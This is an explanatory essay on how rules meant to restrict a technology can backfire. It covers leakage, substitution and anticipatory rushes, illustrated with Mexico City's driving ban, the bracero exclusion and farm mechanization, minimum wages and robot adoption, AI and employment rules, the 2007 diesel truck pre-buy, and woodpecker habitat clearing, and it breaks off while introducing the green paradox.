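# When rules meant to slow a technology speed it up or make it more dangerous

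## What does it mean for a rule to backfire?

Governments restrict technologies to reduce the harm they do, or to protect people whose jobs or health they threaten. Some of these restrictions backfire, leaving a technology more widely used or more harmful than it would have been without them. In 1989, for example, Mexico City's government banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday a week, determined by the last digit of their license plate. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, found no evidence in readings from air-monitoring stations that the ban had made the air cleaner. It had, however, increased the number of vehicles in circulation. According to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, the easiest way around the ban was to buy a second car.

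A rule backfires when the use or the harm of the technology it targets is higher than it would have been without the rule. The comparison is with a world that nobody gets to observe, which evaluators call the counterfactual. In the World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who assess public programs, the effect of a program is a subtraction:

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

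Y is the outcome of interest, P = 1 means the program is in place, and P = 0 means it is not. Researchers can measure the first term but can only estimate the second, the counterfactual, which is the same outcome for the same people at the same moment without the program. For a rule that restricts a technology, let Y be total use or total harm, counted everywhere. A positive α then means the rule backfired. A negative α means it held the technology back, even if use kept climbing after the rule began.

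This is a much narrower criticism than the usual ones against regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar distinction in his article *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990). He called a regulatory strategy self-defeating if it achieves the opposite of its intended purpose, or of the only public-spirited justification anyone can offer for it. His definition excludes rules that merely cost more than they are worth. It also excludes rules with unwelcome side effects, unless those effects are bad enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

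*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on assessing AI policy, uses a broader category, regulatory failure, which covers any intervention that misses its stated objectives or does net harm to society. By that test, a rule that changed nothing would have failed, though it would not have backfired. The phrase "unintended consequences" covers all of these cases. Energy economists already define "backfire" by a threshold. When efficiency improves, people often consume more, and Wallenborn (2015) applies the term when that extra consumption exceeds the energy savings that theory predicted.

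### Use and harm can move in opposite directions

A rule can reduce how much people use a technology while increasing the total harm it does. Suppose a country bans an activity that runs at 100 units a year, with each unit doing 1 unit of harm. Sixty units stop for good. The other 40 move abroad, to a place with older equipment or laxer inspection, where each does 3 units of harm. Use has fallen from 100 to 40, but harm has risen from 100 to 120.

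The offset ratio puts this in one number:

offset ratio = harm added elsewhere ÷ harm removed where the rule applies = (40 × 3) ÷ (100 × 1) = 1.2

If the ratio is above 1, the rule has backfired by increasing harm. The denominator is 100, not 60, because the 40 units that moved also stopped causing harm at home.

More generally, if a share *m* of the displaced activity reappears, and each reappearing unit does *k* times as much harm as before, the ratio is *m* × *k*. With 40 percent reappearing, the ban leaves total harm unchanged when each reappearing unit does 2.5 times its old harm. If the activity is equally harmful wherever it happens, the ratio cannot pass 1 unless more activity reappears than the rule removed. So anyone who claims that a rule increased harm needs to explain why the displaced activity is more dangerous in its new form, or why the rule created extra activity. A good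 deal of displacement will meet neither condition.

A rule can also increase a product's use while reducing the total harm it causes. Suppose a safety standard halves the harm from each unit and reassures buyers so well that sales rise from 100 units to 150. Total harm falls by a quarter, because 150 units now cause as much harm as 75 did before. The standard has succeeded if the goal was a safer product but backfired if the goal was less use, so a claim that a rule backfired has to name the outcome being judged.

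Climate economists have long used nearly the same fraction. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in CO2 emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. A rate above 100 percent would mean that cutting emissions in one region raises the world total. Some models produced very high rates, mainly because they assumed increasing returns to scale, strategic behavior by energy-intensive firms, and products that are interchangeable regardless of origin. The IPCC also cited studies that make rates above 100 percent look unlikely in practice. The tradeable, energy-intensive industries that could plausibly move abroad accounted for only 15 to 20 percent of CO2 emissions in industrialized countries.

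Carbon is a convenient case because a ton of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so counting tons measures harm. Even so, people confuse leakage of emissions with leakage of production or investment. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* separates the two and notes that treating them as overlapping gives an environmental justification to measures that protect domestic industry. If a steel plant moves to a country with cleaner electricity, the first country's economy loses, but total emissions may well fall.

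The offset ratio doesn't measure the size of the net harm. A rule that removes 1,000 units of harm and adds 1,050 has a ratio of only 1.05, yet it does more net damage than a rule that removes 2 and adds 6, which has a ratio of 3. The ratio also leaves out compliance costs, so a rule with a ratio of 0.9 hasn't backfired but may still reduce harm too little to justify its cost.

### Substitution, relocation and the anticipatory rush

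Relocation, which economists usually call leakage, happens when a regulated activity moves to a place where the rule does not apply. The numerator of the ratio then includes the harm from that activity at the new place's rate. Activity can also shift without a factory moving. The IPCC describes how falling demand for fossil fuels in the countries that act lowers the price, so people in other countries burn more.

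Substitution is a switch from what a rule covers to something similar that it does not cover. If users replace 100 banned units with 80 units of an exempt variant that does 1.5 units of harm each, the added harm is again 120 and the ratio again 1.2, though nothing has crossed a border. Mexico City's drivers seem to have substituted in two ways. They bought second cars, and pollution on weekends and late at night rose relative to weekdays, which Resources interprets as a sign of driving at hours outside the ban. Some definitions combine substitution and relocation. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, defines *leakage effect* to include increases outside the regulated sector as well as outside the jurisdiction. Separate names are more useful to anyone writing a rule, because a government can widen its definitions to cover substitutes but cannot legislate for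 other jurisdictions.

An anticipatory rush is extra activity between the announcement of a rule and the day it takes effect. Here the harm "elsewhere" is harm at an earlier date, and the ratio of added to removed harm depends heavily on the period counted. Suppose a ban removes 100 units of harm a year, and people cause 130 extra units before it starts. The ratio is 1.3 after one year of the ban and 0.65 after two, because the ban keeps removing harm while the rush happened only once. A rush therefore does the most damage when the rule is short-lived, or when the hurried activity leaves behind something that keeps doing harm.

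One rule can set off all three responses, and their harms add up in the numerator. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI regulation, expects at least two of them from laws that sort AI systems into risk categories. Paz argues that companies will shift functions across organizational or national boundaries and swap regulated practices for less visible ones nearby, so these laws will displace harm rather than eliminate it. Paz bases this on how complex systems tend to behave, not on measurements, and doesn't establish how much harm would be displaced, which determines whether the laws backfire. If 40 percent of the harm turns up elsewhere, for example, the law has still eliminated the other 60 percent.

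### When the rule is about something else

Some rules meant for another purpose change how much people use a technology. From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let Mexican seasonal workers, known as braceros, work on American farms. The US government ended the program to raise wages and employment for domestic farm workers. After that, California's tomato growers turned to harvesting machines. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) found no statistically significant effect of the exclusion on the domestic labor market.

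Whether this counts as a backfire depends on which outcome we consider. The rule apparently increased machine use, but officials had not set out to hold back tomato harvesters. They cared about wages and jobs, and the estimated effect on those is indistinguishable from zero. The policy failed by the standard of Carvão and colleagues, but it was not self-defeating by Sunstein's, which would require evidence that domestic workers ended up worse off than if the braceros had stayed.

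We can judge a rule written to restrict a technology by whether it did what its writers wanted for that technology. If a rule was written to raise wages, we have to judge its effects on the technology and on the workers separately, and the two answers may differ. The wage cases are still relevant because they show how quickly people adopt a machine when a rule takes away the alternative.

### What evidence would show a backfire

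After the braceros left, Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz reported success, citing a nationwide rise in farm wages during 1965 and growth in domestic seasonal employment in California, Michigan and Texas. Clemens and colleagues later used government archives to measure how heavily each state had relied on braceros. They found that wages had also risen in states that never had any, and that in the years after the exclusion they rose faster there than in the states that lost workers. Wirtz had compared 1965 with 1964, but to judge the exclusion's effect he needed to compare 1965 with what would have happened that year if the braceros had stayed.

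Before-and-after comparisons can also make a rule seem to backfire when it didn't, especially if the technology is growing quickly. Suppose use is on course to double from 100 to 200, but reaches only 150 under a new rule. The rule seems to have caused a 50 percent increase over the year before, although it cut use by a quarter from what it would have been. AI use will rise after almost any restriction, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the restriction worked. A rush before a rule takes effect also distorts the comparison by raising the starting point. If people add 130 units to the usual 100 in the last year before a ban, the fall from 230 to zero makes the ban look more than twice as effective as it is.

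Researchers use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The World Bank handbook sets three conditions for a good one: the two groups would be alike on average without the program, they would react to it in the same way, and no other intervention reaches one group more than the other during the study. Relocation makes the third condition hard to meet, because the rule also affects the places the activity moves to. A researcher studying the ban that sent 40 units abroad, for example, might use the receiving country as the comparison. If harm falls by 100 units in the first country and rises by 120 in the second, subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent reduction of 220, although total harm has risen by 20. A sound study would draw its comparison from a place the activity did not reach, and add together the harm in the two countries where it occurred.

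Clemens and colleagues faced a version of this problem. The threat of bringing in braceros may have kept wages low in Vermont. If so, they could not use Vermont to estimate what would have happened without the policy change. That threat should have been more credible in states with a few braceros than in states with none, yet the results held when the researchers dropped the states with none. This reduces the concern but doesn't eliminate it.

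The timing of adoption is a second kind of evidence. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers adopted them at first. Adoption in California rose sharply immediately after the exclusion, while Ohio, which the exclusion barely affected, had no comparable rise. Two states are a limited comparison, but Clemens and colleagues knew of no such data for any others. The timing could also fit the reverse explanation, that growers let the program end because machines had already made it unnecessary. Clemens and colleagues point out, however, that congressional support for the program fell sharply in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on it, which counts against this explanation.

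The measure also has to include activity outside the rule's reach. The official counts of seasonal farm workers left out unauthorized ones, so growers might have kept much the same workforce off the books. Clemens and colleagues found little sign of this in the short term. More than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico. Border apprehensions did not rise substantially in the years just after the exclusion, even though enforcement effort did not fall. A broader count of all hired farm workers gave a similar result, though it lacked figures for 11 of 46 states. For many technologies, this requirement is the hardest to meet. The activity that a rule pushes out of sight often goes unrecorded, so a study that relies only on records will make the rule look better than it is.

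## Do rules that protect workers speed up the machines that replace them?

Suppose a machine costs $48,000 a year to own and run, and does the work of two people who each put in 2,000 hours. At $11 an hour those two people cost $44,000, so a firm that switches to the machine loses $4,000 a year. At $12.50 they cost $50,000, and switching saves $2,000. The wage at which the firm breaks even is the machine's yearly cost divided by the hours of work it replaces:

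break-even wage = $48,000 ÷ 4,000 hours = $12 an hour

A rule that raises pay from $11 to $12.50 makes the machine worth buying, even if the people who wrote it weren't thinking about automation. An increase from $11 to $11.75 would not, and an increase from $13 to $15 would make no difference because the firm would already have bought the machine. The effect of a wage rule on automation therefore depends on how many employers are close to their break-even wage when the rule takes effect. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper with early evidence from online freelancing in Kenya, applies the same reasoning to AI. Where labor is cheap, the gains from automating may not outweigh the initial cost and the risk of errors.

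If the machine's price falls by 5 percent a year, it will cost about $43,300 after two years and pay for itself even at a wage of $11. The firm would then have bought the machine anyway, and the wage rule made it buy two years earlier. A researcher who looked only at those two years would attribute the purchase to the rule, while one who looked ten years later would find no effect.

### Adopting a machine and inventing one

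The machine in this example already exists, but high wages can also encourage people to invent new ones. Inventors and firms tend to develop technology that saves whatever input has become scarce or expensive, which economists call directed technical change. Adoption mostly affects the employers a rule covers, but employers anywhere can use an invention, even in places that never had the rule and even after the government repeals it.

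In theory, a shortage of workers could lead to more invention or less, and only data can show which effect is larger. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) contrasts two kinds of technology. A tomato harvester brings in the same crop with fewer people, so a shortage of workers makes it more valuable and should encourage inventions like it. A shortage should discourage inventions like a new fertilizer, which gets more output from the same land and labor and so is worth more when there are many workers to use it with.

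### The end of the bracero program

The best-studied test is the end of the bracero program, which had brought Mexican seasonal workers to American farms. President Kennedy said the program clearly harmed domestic workers' wages and jobs, and it seemed just as clear that farmers with fewer workers to choose from would have to pay more. In 1961 a sociologist told Congress that it had repealed the law of supply and demand by extending the program. The government began to restrict the program in March 1962 by greatly raising the wage growers had to pay braceros, and ended it in December 1964. Clemens and colleagues put the number of workers excluded at almost half a million, but that was the program's yearly size at its peak in the 1950s. By 1964 it had shrunk to about 180,000.

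They measured each state's exposure to the exclusion as the share of its seasonal farm workers who were braceros in 1955. In six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas) the share exceeded 20 percent, and it averaged about a third. The other states had few braceros or none. The core of the analysis is a regression:

outcome = state effect + date effect + γ × (exposure × after exclusion)

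The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the date effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as the general rise in farm wages in 1965. γ is the additional change in states that lost more workers. It measures the effect of the exclusion only if farm wages in exposed and unexposed states would have followed similar trends had the braceros stayed.

γ was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero for both wages and domestic employment. Noisy data can hide a real effect, so it matters which effects Clemens and colleagues could rule out. In a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the seasonal workforce, their model predicts that wages would rise by about 12 percent if farmers could change nothing about how they farmed, by about 3 percent if they could only buy more of the equipment they already used, and not at all if they could also switch to different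 technology or crops. The data were inconsistent with the first prediction at the 1 percent significance level and with the second at the 5 percent level, but fit the third.

While some growers pick by hand and others by machine, no grower has reason to pay pickers much more than the machine's break-even wage. A shortage of pickers then leads to more machines, and wages might not rise at all.

Ending the bracero program could speed up mechanization only where a suitable machine existed, and many bracero crops had none. Tomato growers had the harvester, and cotton growers were even further along in switching to machines. Machines harvested 8 percent of upland cotton in 1950 and 78 percent by 1964, so most of the change came before the program ended. But earlier restrictions on braceros had pushed growers in Texas's Lower Rio Grande Valley to mechanize. Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce,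 celery and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machine, and production of these crops in the exposed states fell relative to other states and stayed down.

San measured invention using 2,563 American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 that mention at least one of 16 crops, and assigned each patent to the first crop in its text. In 1964 foreign workers did 55 percent of the seasonal work in lettuce but 2 percent in tobacco. After the program ended, each additional percentage point of foreign labor in a crop went with 3.3 percent more patents a year. A crop whose share of foreign labor was one standard deviation higher, or about 16 percentage points, gained nearly three patents a year on top of an average of four. The effect fell to 2.3 percent per point when San weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of quality.

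The increase peaked three to four years after the exclusion and hadn't faded 15 years later. San infers that some inventions were nearly ready when the braceros left, because the increase came so quickly, and that most of the later ones were new, because it lasted. The increase was also stronger for the farming tasks that used the most labor, as the theory predicts.

Patents for the least exposed crops barely changed after 1965, which counts against the possibility that inventors merely switched their attention from tobacco to lettuce. Such a switch would have produced a similar result, because the method compares crops with one another. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simpler regression gave 1.5 percent per point, and one that used distance from Mexico to predict each crop's exposure gave 4.9 percent.

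The new machines limited farm owners' losses but didn't make up for them. San found that farm values fell more in the counties that had relied most on braceros, at least within the states that had taken part in the program.

An earlier restriction had a similar effect on farms but not in cities. In the 1920s the United States set quotas that sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Because immigrants in different areas came from different countries, the quotas affected some areas more than others, and Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2023) compared these areas in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*. American-born workers in the areas that lost more immigrants gained no earnings advantage. Farmers there shifted toward more capital-intensive methods, but urban employers found other workers, including Americans from other areas and immigrants from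 Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover. Mining, which had depended heavily on immigrants, contracted. Employers seem to turn to machines when they can't easily find other workers.

### Minimum wages and robots

Minimum wages raise the cost of workers without reducing the number available. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied their effect on American manufacturers from 1992 to 2021. The study followed about 240,000 single-site firms and used customs records to see when each began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

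States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways that could affect automation, so the researchers compared firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties have similar local economies but different minimum wages. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by 8.4 percent in this comparison, and by roughly 8 percent across their methods.

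These percentages are relative to the average adoption rate. If 10 firms in 1,000 would otherwise adopt robots, for example, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage would bring the number to about 11. The likelihood of adoption rises almost in proportion to the minimum wage, but if few firms would buy robots anyway, the rule will lead only a few more to buy them. The paper doesn't measure what happened to the workers.

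Other studies suggest that the response depends on the kind of firm. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent in 2016, medium and large firms became more likely to import robots, but the increase had no significant effect across firms as a whole. German plants with many manual workers in routine jobs were the most likely to adopt robots after the country introduced a minimum wage in 2015. Dai and Qiu, in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, estimated that American establishments also added about $10,000 to $67,000 a year to their IT budgets in the three years after a large minimum wage increase.

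Firms also applied for more automation patents after their home state raised its minimum wage, but not for more patents of other kinds, according to research that Amrita Nain and Yan Wang summarized for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The increase appeared in industries with many minimum-wage workers but not in those with few, so a general boom in innovation is an unlikely explanation.

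### The dispute over California's $20 wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. For *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®* (2025), Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed restaurant owners and managers along one street in Santa Cruz and concluded that the law was accelerating automation. At the local Taco Bell, customers could order only from kiosks. The researchers also visited a Bay Area Burger King that had spent two months testing an AI system for drive-through orders. Management confirmed that the system was meant to replace a staff member, and the owner was preparing to install it elsewhere. The team later extended its research to owners and managers representing more than 100 restaurants.

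The interviews are good evidence that these restaurants were automating but weak evidence that the law was the reason. Capital & Main reported that Michael Reich, an economist at UC Berkeley, objected that the researchers had no control group and did not interview workers. One of their examples, Chipotle's machine for preparing avocados, dates from July 2023, two months before the governor signed the law. In UC Santa Cruz's *Exploring the potential impacts of California’s minimum wage for fast food workers* (2026), Owen concedes that some of the automation was a natural development but argues that wage pressure sped it up.

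The price of kiosks is another reason to doubt that the higher wage did much to spread them. Each costs upward of $5,000, which would pay an order-taker for 250 hours at $20 an hour or about 313 hours at $16. Upkeep adds to the cost, and a kiosk may not replace a whole employee, but most kiosks worth buying at a $20 wage were probably worth buying at $16. The higher wage is more likely to have mattered for expensive or unproven equipment, such as the AI ordering system.

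Economists have also reached different conclusions about jobs. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) estimated that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent, much less than the 25 percent increase in the legal minimum. In a standard comparison with other places, employment fell by an estimated 0.19 percent for each 1 percent increase in wages. Weighting those places to match California's earlier path reduced the estimate to 0.04 percent, which implies a loss of only about 0.3 percent of jobs. Workers also left their jobs much less often.

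Jeffrey Clemens (not the Clemens of the bracero study), Edwards and colleagues (2025) find a larger loss in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, with employment down about 3.5 percent after two years. The largest estimate comes from Hitanshu Pandit, who measured staffing by the phones that stayed in a restaurant for at least four hours. In Northeastern Global News' *What happened after the fast-food pay raise in California*, Pandit reports an 8 percent drop relative to full-service restaurants, which could reflect fewer workers, shorter hours or both. Reich's study found no job losses and an 11 percent rise in weekly pay, according to *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026).

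The total pay of fast-food workers as a group falls only if employment drops by about as large a percentage as wages rise, an elasticity of around −1. The lowest elasticity across Dube's 32 specifications was −0.29. If employment fell 3.5 percent while wages rose by Dube's 7 percent, the elasticity would be −0.5, and the group would still earn more in total, although the people who lost jobs would not. Only Pandit's figure implies that the group's total pay would fall slightly.

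None of these job figures measures how much the law increased automation, because a restaurant could install kiosks and move its order-takers to the kitchen, or cut shifts without buying any machines. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare how quickly the same chains installed kiosks in California and in other states.

### Taxes, layoff rules and AI

A payroll tax raises the cost of labor without raising workers' pay. *Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) studied an increase in Norway's payroll tax that the EU had required. Firms facing larger tax increases cut employment sharply, spent more on research and development, and automated more. Their productivity rose, but the share of their income that went to workers fell. The result concerns automation in general, not AI specifically.

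Rules that make it harder to dismiss people can instead slow automation. Say the firm considering the $48,000-a-year machine must pay $6,000 to dismiss each of its two workers. If it spreads that $12,000 over three years, the machine in effect costs $52,000 a year, and the break-even wage rises from $12 to $13 an hour. At $12.50 an hour, the firm now keeps its workers.

Evidence on AI fits this reasoning. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), a European Commission working document, compares firms across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Adoption of AI and other technologies that require firms to reorganize work is lower where employment protection is stricter, particularly among large established firms. The link is weaker for digital tools that firms can add without much reorganization, as we would expect if the cost of dismissing or reassigning staff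 were the obstacle. This is only an association, and countries with strict employment laws differ from others in many other ways.

A new firm has no one to dismiss, so its break-even wage stays at $12. It may even prefer the machine, because anyone it hires could be expensive to dismiss later. Layoff rules can therefore protect current workers while doing little for job seekers.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) separates these groups in a simulated labor market where AI systems compete with people for work. The firms begin with 250 positions, and AI costs 70 percent of the human wage. Introducing AI reduces human employment by 12.2 workers. If firms may not dismiss anyone, the loss is 5.0 workers, all because AI takes openings that people would otherwise have filled. The ban prevents about 60 percent of the loss in this model, though the split between layoffs and lost hiring depends on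 the price of AI.

Courts in Hangzhou and Beijing have moved toward such a rule. In two cases, they ruled that companies cannot dismiss workers simply to replace them with AI, according to The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do*. Chinese employers can still use AI, and the rulings as reported don't require them to fill a vacancy with a person.

### Restricting the machine itself

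Unions and governments can also restrict machines directly. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts ratified in February 2025 raises wages by about 62 percent over six years, which on its own would make automated equipment more attractive to port operators. But it also keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human involvement. Operators cannot buy such equipment while the contract lasts, however much money it would save them.

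The ban rules out the response that wage increases encourage, but operators can still introduce partly automated equipment under conditions set out in the contract, and shippers can send some cargo through ports the contract doesn't cover. Whether the ban slows automation overall depends on how much traffic and investment shift to these alternatives.

### Are these rules backfires?

Like the bracero exclusion, most of the rules in this section did not target a technology. California's legislators, for example, wanted higher pay for fast-food workers. Any extra robots or kiosks are a side effect of such rules, not a backfire in the strict sense. The rules should be judged by whether workers ended up worse off.

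Most estimates for California imply that fast-food workers' total pay went up. Nain and Wang come closer to showing harm. They found that, after minimum-wage increases, a 10 percent rise in automation patents went with a 1.6-percentage-point fall in the share of jobs held by workers without a college education who did routine tasks. But a group's share of jobs can fall without its total pay falling. Robert Seamans, one of the economists behind the robot study, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the study's findings don't mean minimum wages are inherently harmful, and he recommends pairing them with retraining and other support.

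The port contract is different because the union wanted to limit the machines themselves. The contract would have backfired in the strict sense if it led to more automation across all ports than there would have been otherwise. The Chinese rulings protect workers from dismissal without trying to limit AI, so the main test for them is whether more people keep or find work. The simulation suggests that more people would, but job seekers would still lose openings to AI.

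## Does announcing a rule make people rush to beat it?

Governments usually announce a rule months or years before it takes effect, so that people have time to prepare. That also gives them time to avoid it. Imagine a pollution standard that will add $8,000 to the price of a $100,000 truck from January 1. A trucking company that planned to buy one in April can escape the extra cost by buying in December, four months early. If it borrows at 9 percent a year, those four months cost it $3,000 in interest, so it comes out $5,000 ahead. A company that didn't need a truck for another year would pay $9,000 in interest to save $8,000, and should wait. Interest runs at $750 a month, so the longest head start worth paying for is:

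$8,000 ÷ $750 a month ≈ 10.7 months

In the rush, people therefore buy early what they had planned to buy over most of the rule's first year, so sales should slump during that year. A costlier rule leads them to bring forward purchases planned for even later.

### Activity brought forward and activity added

The trucking company would have bought its truck with or without the standard, so buying it a few months early didn't change the total number of trucks. Other rushes add activity that might never have happened. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) reports that in early 1999, after North Carolina regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year. Even if they would eventually have drained all of it, the state lost some of that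 wetland up to 20 years early. If they would have left some of it alone, the rush destroyed wetland that would otherwise have survived.

If people rush to do something before a rule takes effect that they would have done later without the rule, the rush usually reduces the rule's benefit without making it worse than having no rule. The rule can backfire if the rush adds activity that would not otherwise have happened, or if acting early does damage that acting later would not.

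### Trucks bought before the 2007 diesel standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized new emission limits for heavy diesel engines from model year 2007 onward. The limits cut the soot an engine could emit per unit of work by 90 percent, and nitrogen oxides by slightly more. The agency expected trucks to cost $3,230 more to buy, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Under the assumptions in the example above, an increase of $3,230 would justify buying about four months early, and an increase of $10,000 about 13 months early.

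Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for a rush in monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from economic output, the price of oil, the year and the season, then checked whether actual sales differed from the prediction around July 2007, when they say the standard began. Sales were about 4,450 a month above the prediction for seven months, or roughly 31,000 trucks in all, and then below it by a similar amount for the next seven, as we would expect if buyers had only changed when they bought.

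The size of the rush is uncertain. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins varied the window between four and eight months, their estimate ranged from about 2,250 to 7,400 extra trucks a month, partly because oil prices were volatile at the time. The trade press dated the rush earlier. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported in March 2007 that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 into 2006, and that analysts estimated around 55,000 such purchases. Dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines, so sales from that stock might explain why the increase shows up in early 2007, but this is a guess.

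Environmental groups dispute that there was a rush. ERM (2022), a consultancy hired by three of them, compared heavy trucks with other vehicles and found no firm basis for concluding that engine rules had materially changed when trucks were sold. Cooke (2022), in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic*, argues that companies were replacing an unusually old fleet before 2007 and then stopped buying because a recession was coming. Cooke works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups that commissioned the ERM study. Truck makers also have an interest, and they funded the studies that found the largest effects.

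Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered comparison groups but rejected them because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time, Mexico followed a model year later, and car sales respond differently to the economy. ERM's result depends on its comparison vehicles being better than these. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy-truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before an earlier diesel standard took effect, which also makes coincidence less likely. Some early buying in 2006 and 2007 therefore seems likely, although its scale is in doubt.

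Even a large rush would have delayed the standard's benefit without cancelling it. Suppose companies buy 1,000 trucks a year, each truck lasts ten years, and the standard cuts a truck's yearly emissions from 1.0 unit to 0.1. If companies buy 300 of the first year's trucks early, then:

cost of the rush = 300 × (1.0 − 0.1) × 10 = 2,700 units

saving from each later year's trucks = 1,000 × (1.0 − 0.1) × 10 = 9,000 units

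In the first year companies buy only 700 clean trucks, which save 6,300 units, compared with 9,000 in each later year. The rush therefore reduces the savings by 2,700 units, as much as postponing the standard by 0.3 of a year, or a little under four months. It doesn't add pollution compared with having no standard, because the 300 trucks bought early would have been just as dirty without one.

Early buying can do some good at first. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, the extra trucks lower freight rates, and owners retire their oldest and dirtiest vehicles because these no longer earn enough to cover their running costs. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) concludes that early sales before 2007 had minimal effects on emissions in 2022.

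A stricter American truck standard for model year 2027 has created a similar but weaker incentive to buy early, because buyers can't be sure what the rule will require. *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that some fleets were considering a small early purchase in January 2026. In July the EPA proposed amendments that a coalition including the environmental group NRDC (2026) says would deeply undermine the standard's emissions reductions. Companies that buy early to avoid a rule get little for the interest they pay if the government then weakens the rule.

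### Landowners who cut their trees before the woodpeckers came

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of a protected animal, but on private land the restriction applies only once the animal lives there. An owner whose pines might attract a red-cockaded woodpecker is free to cut them until one arrives. Although the bird had been on the endangered list since 1970, the restriction started at a different time for each owner, on the day a woodpecker moved in.

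Owners could prevent that day from coming by cutting their pines before they became suitable habitat. The birds prefer to nest in pines more than 70 years old and rarely use trees younger than 30 even for feeding. Waiting was a financial risk because guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and protecting 200 acres could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber.

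Lueck and Michael studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that government surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. Owners cut 385 of them between the visits. Woodpeckers can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, so Lueck and Michael measured the risk that birds would arrive by counting the colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They then estimated how this risk affected the chance of cutting, allowing for soil quality and the age, species and value of the trees.

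| Age of the pines | Chance of cutting with no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of cutting with 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

The 10-mile count gave similar results. The 5-mile count gave a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, perhaps because some of those plots already had woodpeckers, so their owners could not legally cut the trees. Having 171 colonies within 15 miles instead of 7 also lowered the average age at which pines were cut by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes while most made none. One landowner, Ben Cone, went from cutting pines at 80 years to cutting them at 40.

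The plots with the most woodpeckers nearby were in one region, the Sandhills, and something else about that region might have led owners to cut early. Two later findings make this less likely. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear all the trees when they did. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s, when the government had begun to ask less of landowners. If a lasting feature of the Sandhills had caused the early cutting, the cutting would have continued through those years.

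Landowners who cut pines at 40 years instead of 80 sell the timber sooner, but the trees never become old enough for nesting. Lueck and Michael estimated that early cutting in the Sandhills between 1984 and 1990 removed enough forest to have housed 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. The Act protected the forest around those colonies, but nobody knows how many of them would have disappeared without it.

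If the Act saved all 84, the offset ratio (harm added divided by harm removed) is between 0.25 and 0.8, so the Act helped the woodpecker on balance. If it saved only 40, the ratio is between about 0.5 and 1.7, so the Act may have backfired on private land. Even that would not mean it harmed the species overall, because in 1995 nearly four-fifths of the surviving colonies lived on public land, where managers have different incentives. The follow-up study found that the Act reduced cutting in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest.

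### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy could make owners of fossil fuels rush to sell them, which he called a "green paradox." A coal owner can sell each ton only once. If a ton would earn $50 in profit today and $55 next year, an owner who can get 5 percent interest should wait, because $55 next year is worth about $52.40 now.

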